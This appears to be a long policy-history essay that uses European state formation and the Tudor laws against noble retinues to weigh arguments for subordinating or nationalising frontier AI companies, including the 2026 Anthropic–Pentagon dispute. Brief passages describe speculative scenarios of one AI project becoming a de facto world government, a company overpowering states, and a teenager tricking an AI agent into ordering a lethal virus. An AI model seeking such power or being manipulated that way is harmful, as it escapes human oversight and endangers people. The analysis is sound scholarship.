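# State formation by disarming rival armed powers as a precedent for an AI monopoly

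## The argument from disarming private armies to controlling frontier AI

State formation is the process by which rulers with patchy control over their lands established permanent armies, taxation and administration across a whole territory. In Europe, much of this happened between about 1450 and 1860, and a good part of it consisted of disarming nobles, privateers, mercenary captains and trading companies. In 2026, several writers argued that governments will have to treat the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence in much the same way.

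Around 1500 a European king was one armed power among many. A great lord often had a castle, and he kept a retinue of men who took his fees or wore his badge and would fight for him. Towns had walls and militias. Shipowners went to sea as privateers, with a government license, called a letter of marque, to capture enemy ships for profit. Captains raised companies of soldiers and hired them out to whichever ruler paid. Kings could not do without these people. The sociologist Charles Tilly observed in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) that no king could fight a war unless some of the lords brought their men, and those same lords were his rivals.

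Richard Neville, Earl of Warwick, was about as powerful as a subject could be. By 1456 he had vast estates and, as constable of Calais, commanded England's largest standing army. He helped Edward IV take the throne in 1461, changed sides after Edward snubbed him, and briefly restored Henry VI before dying at the battle of Barnet in 1471. Brad Littlejohn retells the story in the American Affairs essay *Over-Mighty Subjects* (2021) and repeats Adam Smith's report that Warwick fed thirty thousand men a day at his tables. Smith was writing three centuries later and gave the number as hearsay, so it is better evidence of Warwick's reputation than of his strength. Warwick's command at Calais is better established, but it is an odd example of a private army because he held it by royal appointment.

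### Holding force and authorising it

Edward IV lacked a monopoly on force. The usual wording of that idea comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined a state in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) as a body of people that "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" inside its own borders. Weber noted that in earlier times, kin groups and many other kinds of institutions had treated the use of force as quite normal.

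The word "successfully" in Weber's definition means that a government doesn't qualify as a state if armed men can ignore its commands, however good its legal claim to rule. Weber adds that other institutions and individuals have a right to use force only to the extent that the state permits it, so the state need not own every weapon. A privateer with a letter of marque is consistent with the definition because a government gave him his right, while a lord who makes war on his neighbour because his family has always done so is not.

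Elsewhere in the lecture, Weber describes a stronger kind of control. He argues that the modern state begins when a monarch expropriates the people who possess the means of war, administration and finance in their own right, much as capitalist firms gradually expropriated independent producers. A ruler who completes this expropriation holds the means of force himself and also decides who else may use force.

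Many rulers had authority over armed force without actually holding it, as Edward did at Calais. A chapter in the *Routledge Handbook of Private Security Studies* makes the point for Europe generally, arguing that private enterprise in war changed in character but continued after public authorities had centralised the legitimate means of warfare. States can also lose control they once had. *Eroding Sovereignty in the Age of "War as a Service"* (Barrett-Taylor and Ford, 2025) argues that states today are losing their exclusive control over legitimate force, apparently with their own consent.

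The European precedent supports a government takeover of AI if rulers needed to hold armed force themselves. If they needed only to authorise others to use it, a government today could leave the technology with private companies and license them.

### What consolidation could mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. Private companies build them, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in the United States. Training produces a file of numbers, the model weights, and whoever copies that file and has enough chips can run the model. Holding frontier AI therefore comes down to holding weights and chips. Weights are hard to guard. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research institute RAND that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence,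 usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

AI consolidation means bringing a country's frontier AI under one authority, and it comes in degrees. Under licensing, the mildest form, companies keep their weights but need a permit to train or release a model. Even licensing would have been a large step for the United States in mid-2025. The one binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI had only required companies to share safety test results, and it had been repealed. A government can go further and direct what a company does with a model the company still owns, for instance by ordering it to serve the army on the army's terms.

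Public ownership can range from a minority shareholding to full nationalisation. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that the president was considering federal shareholdings in the leading AI companies, that one proposal had OpenAI donating shares to a public wealth fund, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. A minority shareholding gives the government dividends and perhaps some votes, but the company keeps control of the model weights. Full nationalisation transfers that control to the government. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) called for this in October, arguing that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction.

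The most centralised option within a country is a single national project that does all of its frontier training. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out that a government could achieve this without formally nationalising any company, because nobody else could train a frontier model if the government's own project took up the necessary computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. It says a national project would probably be the most secure against theft, but warns that such a project could undermine democracy at home and that other states may expect its owner to use the AI against them.

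That last worry shows that "AI monopoly" can mean two things. One authority might control all the frontier AI in its own country while foreign rivals keep building theirs, or it might control all frontier AI everywhere. European disarmament is a precedent only for the domestic kind, because a king who had pulled down his lords' castles still faced the armies of other kings. Similarly, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), think China would probably speed up its own AI development if the West merged its projects into one.

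A worldwide monopoly would have to arise some other way. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes one, in which AI improves itself so quickly that the first project to reach AGI becomes more powerful than every army and is then a de facto world government. The scenario is openly speculative. The paper also treats a private company as the least likely winner, because the company's own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can seize it. A government's own project would not face this obstacle, although other countries might still threaten it.

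### From armed rivals to AI companies

The argument took its present form in March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. The department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* (2026), Ben Thompson started from international law, arguing that law nobody can enforce is fake and that strong states decide what happens. A single capability can change which states count as strong. The United States can bomb Iran, for example, but not North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson took the comparison literally and reasoned that if AI is comparable to nuclear weapons, Anthropic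 is building "a power base that potentially rivals the U.S. military". He concluded that either the company accepts a subservient position, or the government destroys it or removes Amodei.

Noah Smith agreed in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (2026), arguing from the general principle that a nation-state must have a monopoly on force. A state that a private militia can defeat can no longer make laws or keep the public safe. American law already restricts private weapons by their destructive power. A citizen may own a gun, but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb, which could not defeat the whole US military but could destroy a city. People in the AI industry expect frontier AI to become as powerful as a nuclear bomb, and many expect it to become more powerful. Smith therefore argues that a company insisting on full control of it is, in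 effect, asking to keep private nuclear weapons. Otherwise, he pictures "warlords" such as Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk ruling, with the US government surviving as "another legacy organization".

Thompson and Smith argue from the nature of the state and use little history. Littlejohn, in *The Rise of Techno-feudalism* (2026), explicitly compares the frontier AI companies to Warwick, and quotes Sir John Fortescue, Henry VI's chief justice, on the danger to a prince of "a subject of equal power to himself". In his account, a government short of money hands its work to rich subjects, who grow richer, gather dependants, and eventually choose the ruler. But he takes his remedy from Theodore Roosevelt's America, where reformers used the law to make railroads treat all customers fairly. Regulating private companies in this way is much milder than disarming private armies.

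Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. A state can govern only while no private body in its territory can defeat or defy its armed forces.
2. States therefore subordinate or destroy private bodies that are gaining such power.
3. Frontier AI may give a company power of this kind.
4. So states will subordinate the companies that build frontier AI.
5. An elected government has a better claim to such power than a company's executives have.
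6. So states should subordinate those companies.

The opening premise is nearly true by Weber's definition of a state. The claim that states put down such private powers is historical, and it holds less strictly than Thompson's word "tolerable" suggests. Kings put up with armed lords for a very long time because they needed them. Governments find AI companies useful too. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) sorts relations between states and AI firms into four kinds, with cases from the United States, the European Union, China and Russia, and in two of them one side makes the other stronger. If the precedent holds, we should expect a long period of bargaining as well as confiscation.

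Whether frontier AI can make a company into a rival of the state is a technical question. Thompson granted in March 2026 that current models obviously did not rival the US military, and based his argument on where they were heading. The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* suggests one route, in which AI that is good at coding may help build its own successor, so that a small lead becomes insurmountable. *Could a company overpower nations* describes another, in which police and armed forces depend wholly on one company's AI. The claim that a company could become a rival is in some tension with the prediction that the state will subordinate it. If a government can watch a company closely and seize it in time, as Forethought supposes, then subordination is easy to predict, but the company was never much of a rival. The argument is most worrying when a company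 is strong enough to threaten the state but the state can still win.

The prediction does not depend on the moral claim that an elected government is the better holder. Thompson mostly argues for the prediction. He quotes the democratic case from Palmer Luckey, founder of the arms company Anduril, who asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Thompson agrees with Luckey but calls his own argument "much more basic and brutal". That argument would apply equally to a dictatorship, and Smith likewise says that no nation-state of any kind will let such warlords emerge.

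Even if every step holds, the argument falls well short of justifying an AI monopoly, because a state can subordinate AI companies by licensing them. Thompson wants open-source models, which anyone can download, and thinks that more AI is safer than AI in a few hands. That is hard to reconcile with a state that permits no independent power, because a government cannot easily recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Smith, by contrast, worries about public access to AI. He imagines an angry teenager who tricks an AI agent into ordering him a lethal virus, and asks why the public may use such agents with no licensing or monitoring. That concern has its precedent in gun law and has little to do with disarming powerful nobles.

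### Property, motive and democratic control

Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed* (2026), concedes more to the government than one might expect from a critic. Military contracts are full of restrictions, he notes, such as the conditions in which a manufacturer certifies a fighter jet to fly. Anthropic's terms looked more like policy than like a technical limit, and the military probably should not agree to terms of that sort. But the Biden administration had agreed to them, and so had the Trump administration, in which Ball himself had worked. A customer who comes to dislike a supplier's terms can cancel the contract. The Department of War could also have written a procurement rule to keep such terms out of its contractors' dealings with their own suppliers. Instead it used a label that the government had kept for firms under the control of foreign adversaries, and its secretary, Pete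 Hegseth, announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic at all. (Ball and Thompson both think Hegseth lacked the legal power for that last part.)

Ball objects to how this affects everybody else. If a company can neither set its terms nor refuse a deal, it does not really own what it makes. Investors will want a higher return for that risk, and foreign customers will look for AI that Washington cannot suddenly cut off.

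Smith quotes Ball at length and replies that this is not a question of law, norms or private property, because the state's monopoly on force is at stake. That reply works only if the technical premise is already true. Hardly anyone thinks property rights should protect a private nuclear bomb, but a supplier whose product the army can replace is different, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day the government broke with Anthropic. Smith could answer that the government must act before a company is able to defy it. That may be right, but it is a reason to legislate early and for all developers. Ball agrees that passing a law is the proper way to get a new policy, though he doubts that Congress still works well enough to do it.

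The podcast host Robert Wiblin (2026) accepts that powerful governments may well behave as Thompson says, but objects that Thompson slides from describing this behaviour to telling people to accept it. Wiblin argues that an unlawful act is no less objectionable for being predictable. He also doubts that fear of a rival power explains what the government did. He argues that officials who had just concluded that companies were building something like private nuclear weapons would turn to the whole industry, worry about designs leaking to China, take legislation to Congress, and try to keep AI researchers roughly on their side. Instead, the government punished one company, Anthropic, over a contract, and then accepted from OpenAI the same conditions for ending the contract that it had called intolerable from Anthropic.

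The objection about prediction and acceptance seems right, and it means that history cannot establish step 6 without a moral premise. The point about motive weakens the argument less, because a state can move towards a monopoly on force through quarrels about something else. By Tilly's account, the rulers who built European states had no plan to build them and dealt with rivals piecemeal, crushing some and buying off others. Wiblin does establish that the Anthropic affair is poor evidence that the US government believes the technical premise.

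Wiblin thinks Luckey's phrase "believe in democracy" conflates the idea that elected leaders command the army with the idea that private citizens must work on whatever those leaders want. He cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which almost twice as many Americans backed limits set by the companies that make AI tools as thought the military should be free to use the tools however it wants. The poll doesn't settle who should decide, but it counts against arguments that rest on the people's will. Ball also warns against equating democratic control with government control, and says the gap between them is wider than ever. Adam Thierer goes further in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saying that every communications revolution eventually produces a call for central control.

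The argument also weakens as AI development becomes more consolidated. Luckey compares a company's executives with today's elected government, but a government that held all of a country's frontier AI would be much more powerful, and fewer people could check it. Hadshar and Davidson argue that with a single project, no competing developers would have the expertise and incentive to expose malpractice, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other. They tentatively think merging the Western projects would do more harm than good, though they call the question very uncertain. They had seen no plan for a central project that would reliably hold it to its checks and balances once it had that much power.

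## Theories of why rulers disarm their rivals

The case for subordinating AI companies rests partly on the historical claim that states put down private bodies strong enough to defy them. The best-known explanation of why European rulers did so is Charles Tilly's, which begins by comparing governments to racketeers. Tilly defines a racketeer as "someone who creates a threat and then charges for its reduction". A gangster who takes a weekly fee for not smashing a shop's windows fits the definition. So does a government, to the extent that the dangers it guards against are imaginary or of its own making. Tilly thinks this is common, because governments often provoke or invent foreign threats, and their own taxes and repression are often the greatest danger their subjects face. He grants that people may still find a government's other services worth the price.

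Weber's definition of the state requires its force to be legitimate. Tilly, following the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, defines legitimacy as the probability that other authorities will back a given authority's decisions. They are more likely to back one that controls a lot of force, so on this view legitimacy is partly a result of the monopoly on force.

### How war led to disarmament

Tilly distinguishes four things that rulers and their agents do with organised violence:

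- War making, in which they eliminate or neutralise rivals outside their territory.
- State making, in which they do the same to rivals inside it.
- Protection, in which they do it to the enemies of their supporters, who in earlier European history were mostly landlords, churchmen and the monarch's own armed retainers.
- Extraction, in which they obtain the men, supplies and money for the other three.

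Disarming a great noble is what Tilly calls state making, but his sequence starts with war against outsiders. A lord who fights well comes to dominate a large territory, and he needs soldiers, food, transport and cash from its people to keep fighting. Other powerful men there can obstruct him, so to collect successfully he has to destroy them, neutralise them or win them over. Collecting these resources also creates tax offices, courts, police and account keepers, while war creates a standing army and the officials who supply it. With these he can collect more, hold down rivals more easily and fight a bigger war. He also allies with particular classes, who lend him money or help keep everyone else obedient, and in return he protects them against their own rivals.

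France is one of the few cases for which Tilly gives figures. In 1522 Francis I borrowed 200,000 francs from Paris merchants to fight the emperor Charles V. By 1595 the national debt had reached 300 million francs, and when Louis XIV died in 1715 it was about 3 billion, roughly eighteen years' revenue. Governments across Europe also raised taxes for wars and rarely lowered them all the way back afterwards.

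Rulers did not need to plan a state, because its permanent offices were a by-product of beating their competitors. They also kept the nobility. No king could afford enough officials to reach every village, so before the French Revolution every European government relied on landlords and other local notables to rule for it. Kings kept these people loyal with tax exemptions, honorary offices and claims on the treasury. Governments only later extended their own officials into local communities and encouraged police forces that answered to no private patron. Where ordinary people resisted vigorously, rulers conceded legal rights, representative bodies and courts of appeal.

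Tilly says that his essay contains "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name". It grew out of his historical work, above all on France after 1600, so it is an interpretation of cases he knew well, and he did not present it as a test. The loop he describes is also hard to test, because almost any theory predicts that strong states will have large armies, heavy taxes and many officials. It would count against Tilly if rulers mostly disarmed their nobles during long periods of peace, or if the rulers who fought most left private armies alone. Later researchers have looked for such patterns in data on wars. Records also survive from the campaigns of the Tudors and of Cardinal Richelieu, his main examples of disarmament.

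### Protection as a business

Tilly took much of his economics from Frederic Lane, a historian of Venice who analysed governments as enterprises that sell protection. Competition between armies usually makes protection more expensive, unlike competition between bakers, because each army has to spend more to hold off the other. Lane also thought that violence was cheaper to produce on a large scale, which is another reason to favour monopoly.

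In Tilly's version of the model, suppose it costs a prince £50 million to hold off foreign enemies and keep his subjects in line, and he collects £75 million in taxes for doing it. The £25 million difference is his monopoly profit, which Lane calls tribute. Now suppose a merchant pays £10 of those taxes, while his foreign competitors pay their own princes £15 for the same access to world markets. His £5 advantage over them is his protection rent. A subject can therefore do well under a ruler who overcharges him, if foreign rulers charge their subjects even more.

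Who gets the £25 million depends on who owns the government. If the citizens own it, they will try to lower both the cost of protection and the tribute, which raises protection rents. To extend the example, if they cut taxes to the £50 million that protection costs and the merchant's bill fell in proportion, he would pay about £6.70 and his rent would rise to about £8.30. A self-interested monarch would seek the largest tribute he could get and would not care about the merchant's rent.

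If the managers own the government, as in a military junta, they will take part of their profit as pay. If they raise their own salaries by £10 million, the cost of protection rises to £60 million and the tribute falls to £15 million, but taxpayers still pay £75 million and the managers still take £25 million in all. Anyone who compared only the taxes with the recorded costs would therefore underestimate what these rulers took. Tilly also considers a government owned by a dominant class, which would want both a large tribute and protection rents that suited its businesses. A monopoly on force may well make order cheaper, but the people who pay for order won't necessarily get the saving.

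Tilly objects that a taxpayer who must pay or take the consequences is hardly a customer. *Economic Consequences of Organized Violence* (Lane, 1958) had already answered that compulsion comes in degrees, since people with only one supplier of water also have little choice, and that taxpayers often had alternatives. Serfs ran away to towns where they could hide for a year and a day. Smuggling kept a king from charging as high a salt tax on his frontiers as in the centre of his kingdom. Lane calls exactions plunder only if they are so heavy that the victim cannot keep both paying and producing. That seems too generous to rulers, because a prince who takes everything short of ruin still counts as a seller. But Lane's examples show that subjects who could get out of reach paid less, and a lord behind castle walls was in a similar position.

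Lane also suggests why monopolies on force have grown. In much of medieval Europe, governing more than one province brought more disadvantages than advantages. By the seventeenth century, a government could hardly hold even one province against outsiders unless its army was strong enough to conquer a kingdom. He thought that in an age of atomic weapons there was perhaps no natural monopoly smaller than the whole world. Nearly seventy years later, several states have such weapons and none rules the world, apparently because a state that can destroy its rivals still can't stop them from destroying it. A technology that favours large powers may therefore leave several of them, which is a reason for caution about predictions of a worldwide AI monopoly.

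### Elimination contests and settled bandits

The sociologist Norbert Elias explained monopoly as a result of competition long before Tilly did, in *The Civilizing Process*, published in German in 1939. The volume on state formation did not appear in English until 1982. Linklater and Mennell (2010), in *Norbert Elias, The Civilizing Process*, think this delay is largely why Tilly and other writers on the state so rarely refer to Elias.

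Elwell explains in *Norbert Elias* that Elias's "monopoly mechanism" requires several units of roughly equal power competing for the same scarce resources. The winners take what the losers had and enter the next contest stronger, while the losers become their dependants. Eight lordships might become four, then two, until a single lord controls all the land and the former warriors serve him at court.

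In medieval Europe, the concentration of power kept reversing. While land was the main form of wealth, a victorious lord had to reward his followers with estates, which gave them or their heirs the means to defy him. Elias thinks money broke the cycle. A king with tax revenue could pay soldiers without giving land away, while nobles who lived on fixed rents grew weaker. Massed infantry, later with firearms, made mounted knights less useful. The king could also play the nobility off against the rising merchants and so keep either from becoming a true rival.

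The argument depends heavily on the contests actually eliminating rivals. If the weaker lords can combine against the leader, or if conquering a neighbour costs more than it brings in, several lords may survive indefinitely. Tilly mentions that Poland and Russia remained large but loosely knit, and that the Habsburg Empire broke up. Linklater and Mennell point out that Elias claimed only to have taken "the first steps towards an explanation".

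Elias also thought that the owner of a monopoly tends to lose private control of it. The more a ruler controls, the more administrators he needs. Eventually he depends on them almost as much as they depend on him, and they get a growing share of the proceeds. Elias saw the change from absolute monarchy to democracy as an example. Elwell remarks that Elias names no limits to this process, but one fairly obvious limit is that the ruler must need a great many people to govern.

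Competition may explain how one lord ends up alone, and Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, suggests why his subjects might welcome it. Olson's example is Feng Yu-hsiang, a warlord in 1920s China who was known for suppressing bandits and defeated the sizeable army of one called White Wolf. Feng taxed people heavily, yet most of them apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson reasons that a roving bandit takes what he can and moves on, so people have little reason to produce anything. A stationary bandit, who settles down and monopolises theft, does better by taking a regular share of what they produce and keeping other thieves away. A ruler therefore has a motive to disarm rivals even without a foreign war, because whatever they steal reduces the income he can tax.

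How well a ruler looks after the country depends on his stake in it. If he receives a third of any rise in national income, he will spend on public goods such as courts until the last dollar adds only three dollars to that income, because one of the three comes back to him. The country as a whole would gain from further spending until the last dollar added just one. He will also set the tax rate that brings in the most money. A ruling majority would stop raising taxes sooner, because its members also earn income in the market. Suppose they collect a third of national income in tax and earn another third, and that raising the last dollar of tax reduces national income by three dollars. That dollar then costs them two, one in lost tax and one in lost earnings.

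All of this assumes that the ruler expects to stay in power. If a mill is worth 100 and yields 8 a year in tax, a king who expects to reign for twenty more years would collect 160 from it, ignoring interest, so he gains more by leaving it alone. A king who may lose his throne within the year would gain more by seizing it. Olson concludes that an autocrat with no reason to care about the future becomes a roving bandit again, and he notes that monarchs repudiated loans, debased coins and confiscated property almost countless times. Subjects know that this can happen, and the ruler can't fully reassure them, because no judge in an autocracy has the power to overrule him. Olson suggests that subjects had good reason to wish their king a long life.

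A ruler who has disarmed everyone else has removed the people who could have held him to a promise. Olson thinks that property rights last only in secure democracies, and that democracy arises spontaneously when no leader can overpower the others, as in England in 1689. If each leader has his own region, however, the result may be several small autocracies. In his account of how government becomes limited, freedom therefore depends on the same rival armed powers that burden production in his account of how government begins.

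### Why a king might leave castles standing

In *Castles*, Desierto and Koyama (2026) examine the problem of the king's promises and reach a very different conclusion from Tilly's. They argue that private castles strengthened a feudal king's rule and were not a sign of weak government.

In their model, a king approaches the barons of a territory one after another. Each baron has an endowment of economic and military resources, part of which is his castle and whatever it can protect. A baron who joins the king's coalition pledges his whole endowment in return for a fixed share of the realm's total resources. The king can take a newcomer's share out of his own, which keeps the existing barons loyal, or from barons who have already joined, in which case some of them rebel. A rebel loses his share and can take back only what he can defend, which is his castle. The newcomer sees what the king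 has done and then either joins or fights to stay independent. He has a better chance of winning during a rebellion because the king no longer has the rebels' castles.

The numbers in this example are not from the paper. Suppose the realm's resources, including the newcomer's, total 120. The king keeps half, an older baron is due a tenth, and the other barons have the rest. If the king keeps his word, he receives 60. If he seizes the older baron's tenth, he has 60% of whatever is left after that baron withdraws his castle.

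| Value of the older baron's castle | King keeps his word | King seizes the share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 60% of 110 = 66 |
| 20 | 60 | 60% of 100 = 60 |
| 30 | 60 | 60% of 90 = 54 |

The king gains by cheating if the castle is worth less than 20 and loses money if it is worth more. The newcomer can work this out, so he is more willing to trust the king and join when other barons hold strong castles. If castles throughout the territory are valuable enough, every baron joins and nobody rebels. Territories with few valuable castles tend to form small realms with frequent rebellions. For territories in between, Desierto and Koyama expect either a large realm with rebellions or a small one without them.

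In the example, the older baron's tenth is worth only 12, but he needs a castle worth 20 to protect it, so a baron who is safe from the king would have more by leaving than by staying. The same is true in general. If the king's share is *k*, the baron's is *s* and the realm's resources are *R*, the king no longer gains by cheating once the castle is worth *sR*/(*k* + *s*). That is always more than the baron's own *sR* unless he and the king hold the entire realm between them. In the model, a baron who has joined leaves only if the king cheats him, so this problem doesn't arise. Real barons must have had some further reason to stay, such as custom or a common enemy.

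A poor baron may also have no way to deter the king, because his castle can't be worth more than everything he owns. The king's income is positive whether or not he cheats, and Desierto and Koyama infer from this that a sufficiently valuable castle exists, but that does not follow. The mechanism is plausible for some realms, but they have not shown that it must work in all of them.

Desierto and Koyama apply their model mainly to the years from 900 to 1300. In 1154 England had 225 baronial castles and 49 royal ones. Between 1088 and 1500 the crown generally held about 24% of castles in England and 8% in France, and never more than 39% in Castile, with no upward trend. Philip Augustus, who ruled France from 1180 to 1223 and greatly enlarged the royal domain, gave castles to lords who could hold territory for him, on condition that they return them on request. This is good evidence that strong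 medieval kings were not trying to disarm their barons. It is weaker evidence that kings left castles in private hands to gain credibility, because castles were expensive to garrison and, as Desierto and Koyama say, no king could hope to possess most of them. Kings might have left them in private hands for those reasons alone.

There is some evidence that castles helped barons resist. In earlier work with Hall, they found that a baron was more likely to join the 1215 revolt against King John, which produced Magna Carta, if the rebels in his family network owned more castles. This finding doesn't contradict the model, in which castles make rebellions rarer but also affect who joins once one has begun.

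### Cannon, cost and timing

Desierto and Koyama argue that castles stopped holding feudal realms together because of gunpowder. Once cannon could quickly bring down a castle, a baron's threat to withdraw into it lost its force, and they expect rebellions to have become more common until kings found another basis for order. They point to the Wars of the Roses in fifteenth-century England, where they count 20 pitched battles among 54 engagements. In the First Barons' War of 1215–1217, only 3 of the 60 engagements they count were pitched battles, and nearly all the rest were sieges or other fights over castles.

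The count supports the claim that castles had come to matter less in war, but it does not establish that their decline caused the rebellions, which Desierto and Koyama accept had many causes. France also had large noble revolts, in 1465 and 1485, but its monarchy avoided the prolonged instability of the English one. The French crown had concentrated artillery in its own hands, whereas in England cannon were spread widely among the nobility. Who controlled the cannon may have mattered as much as their effect on castles.

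Tilly is sceptical of this kind of explanation. The economist Richard Bean had argued that fifteenth-century artillery made large centralised states advantageous. Tilly replies that armies turned to artillery sieges of fortified cities only in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and that engineers soon designed fortifications to withstand cannon. Desierto and Koyama accept the second point but observe that private noblemen could not afford such fortresses. A single bastion at Rome cost 44,000 ducats, and in 1542 the builders gave up a plan for eighteen. Tilly concedes that the expense favoured states with more revenue. Both sides therefore accept that the cost of modern defences helped governments against everybody else, but they disagree about whether artillery came early enough to explain why states grew.

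Desierto and Koyama compare the castle to the wealth that companies and rich individuals now keep offshore. Investors may believe a government's promises if it can't easily seize their assets. But offshore wealth gives its owners no military power, and Desierto and Koyama conclude that private firms have very little ability to constrain a modern state. If frontier AI did give a company real power to resist the state, their model would offer a reason to leave some of that power in private hands. Noah Smith and Ben Thompson draw the opposite conclusion from the same possibility.

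### Assumptions that records can check

All these theories treat a ruler as a single calculating person, or something close to it. But some kings were children, and Tilly notes that before the seventeenth century their regencies reliably produced civil wars. Lane's theory requires separating the necessary cost of protection from profit, which royal accounts may not allow. Desierto and Koyama fix in advance the share for which a baron will serve, though in practice he and the king would bargain over it. Further modeling cannot settle whether these simplifications matter.

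The theories also imply different timing for disarmament. If Tilly is right, rulers should have moved against armed nobles when wars made rulers desperate for money and men. On Desierto and Koyama's account, they should have attacked private fortresses only once these had lost most of their value. Richelieu's campaign of the 1620s fits both theories reasonably well, so choosing between them would require closer evidence about which fortresses he pulled down and why.

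Records can also show what disarmed nobles received in exchange. If castles had made the king's promises believable, nobles who gave up their private force should have wanted a substitute, such as a court or an assembly that the king could not ignore. If they settled for pensions and offices that he could take away, they either trusted him or had no choice. A law against private armies may have disarmed people or merely required them to ask permission. Finding out which requires looking at who obtained licences, whom the crown prosecuted, and how many men a lord could still bring to a war.

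## Legal records from England: how the Tudors limited noble retinues

Fifteenth-century English lords retained men to fight, run their estates and advise them on the law. They rewarded these men with an annual fee or with livery, which might be a robe, a hood or a badge. A written contract called an indenture bound some of the more important men to their lord for life. Historians call this bastard feudalism, because fees and favours had largely replaced the land with which earlier lords rewarded service. McKelvie (2012) explains in *The Legality of Bastard Feudalism* that most historians now regard it as an ordinary part of society that could keep order as well as disturb it.

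Kings relied on these followings in wartime. In a draft letter from about August 1512, summarised in British History Online's *Henry VIII* (1920), the northern nobleman Lord Darcy promised to bring 2,000 men against the Scots at short notice. Twelve gentlemen would bring 386 of them, his household and lands would supply 500, and the other 1,114 would come from estates that he managed as steward but did not own. More than half of Darcy's force therefore depended on offices that somebody else had given him.

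A lord could use the same kind of following to intimidate a court. He might support a follower's lawsuit regardless of its merits, a practice contemporaries called maintenance, and jurors who had to face his liveried men had reason to fear deciding against him. Retaining was also a way to recruit for a rebellion.

### The livery laws

The Commons, the house of Parliament where gentry and townsmen sat, began the campaign against livery. The Ames Foundation, a legal history body at Harvard, reprints the 1377 statute and its successors. The 1377 statute describes people of small income who gave out hats and other liveries and charged the wearers the cost of the clothing or even double. Everyone involved swore to support the others in all quarrels, "be they reasonable or unreasonable". Parliament banned livery given for that purpose and otherwise left retinues alone, though later laws went further.

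| Year | Who pressed for it | What it restricted | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1377 | Commons | Livery given to support lawsuits | All other livery |
| 1390 | Petitions in Parliament | Livery from anyone below the higher nobility, or to men outside a lord's household | Knights and esquires with indentures for life |
| 1399 | Henry IV's first Parliament | Badges from any lord, and the king's own badge outside his presence | Service on the borders in wartime |
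| 1406 | Commons | The same, with fines of 100 shillings for giving livery and 40 for taking it | As before |
| 1429 | Commons | Spelled out that women and the counties of Cheshire and Lancashire were covered | Soldiers in the king's wars |
| 1468 | Edward IV | Retaining by any writing, oath or promise | Household servants, officers, lawyers, "lawful service", defence of the realm |
| 1504 | Henry VII | The same, with wider powers for the royal council | As before, plus anyone with the king's written permission |

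The early pressure to limit retinues came mostly from subjects, whereas Tilly's theory would lead us to expect a king disarming his rivals. In 1399 Parliament also restricted royal livery, and Henry IV, who had just deposed Richard II, accepted the limits. Richard had kept a force of Cheshire men whom the chronicler Adam Usk accused of beating, plundering and murdering people with impunity.

Edward IV and Henry VII drove the later laws themselves. *The Livery Act of 1429* (2021) connects the 1468 act with a series of prosecutions after disturbances in Derbyshire. The act was severe on paper. For each month that a lord illegally retained a man, the lord and the man each owed £5. An informer could claim half the money, and judges could convict without a jury after questioning the accused. But the act also protected fees paid for lawful service, past or future, which must have given lords at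 least an arguable defence. The editor of the Ames Foundation's collection asks in a footnote whether this exception negates the statute.

The 1504 act, the toughest of the livery laws, opened with an admission that little had been done to punish offenders. It allowed the chancellor and the royal council to summon suspects even if nobody had complained. It also recognised a system of licences, exempting lords who retained men under a document that the king had signed and sealed.

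McKelvie found 334 cases of illegal livery between 1390 and about 1520, or roughly five every two years for the whole country. Some court rolls have disappeared, so the true number was higher, but only a far higher number would amount to a general campaign against retinues. Under Henry VII, whose reign produced the most indictments, most of the accused were gentry and few were peers.

Similar rules applied to retinues outside England. In 1431 Philip the Good of Burgundy restricted livery to a lord's relatives, officers and household. When Henry VII extended the English laws to Ireland in 1494–5, he let lords there keep retainers for defence as long as they certified who the men were and answered for their conduct.

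The timing fits Tilly's theory poorly, because Henry VII was at peace in 1504, while the needs of war produced exemptions.

### Stone's thesis and Lord Bergavenny

The historian Lawrence Stone thought the greatest triumph of the Tudors, who ruled from 1485 to 1603, was the "ultimately successful assertion of a royal monopoly of violence". Tilly quotes him and divides this achievement into four campaigns: the Tudors broke up the great lords' bands of armed retainers, demolished their fortresses, curbed their habit of settling disputes by force, and discouraged their tenants and dependants from co-operating with them.

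Livery cases and licences mainly provide evidence about the retainers. They also provide some evidence about disputes, because maintenance was a way of winning a quarrel by intimidation, and a little about tenants, because an act of 1487 forbade lords to retain the king's tenants. They don't show what happened to the fortresses.

George Neville, Lord Bergavenny, long looked like the best example of the first campaign. He had helped Henry VII defeat the Cornish rebels at Blackheath in 1497 and was a member of the king's council. In 1507 the king's judges condemned him to pay £70,650 for illegal retaining, which equals the penalty for keeping 471 men for thirty months at £5 a man per month. The Tudor Society gives the number of his retainers as 470, though it puts the fine at £100,000. Henry's account book, transcribed in Tudor Chamber Books' *E36/214 folio 262v (Obligations), 1507*, gives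 £69,900. It also records that Bergavenny had confessed and had transferred lordships and manors to the king's use on account of the debt.

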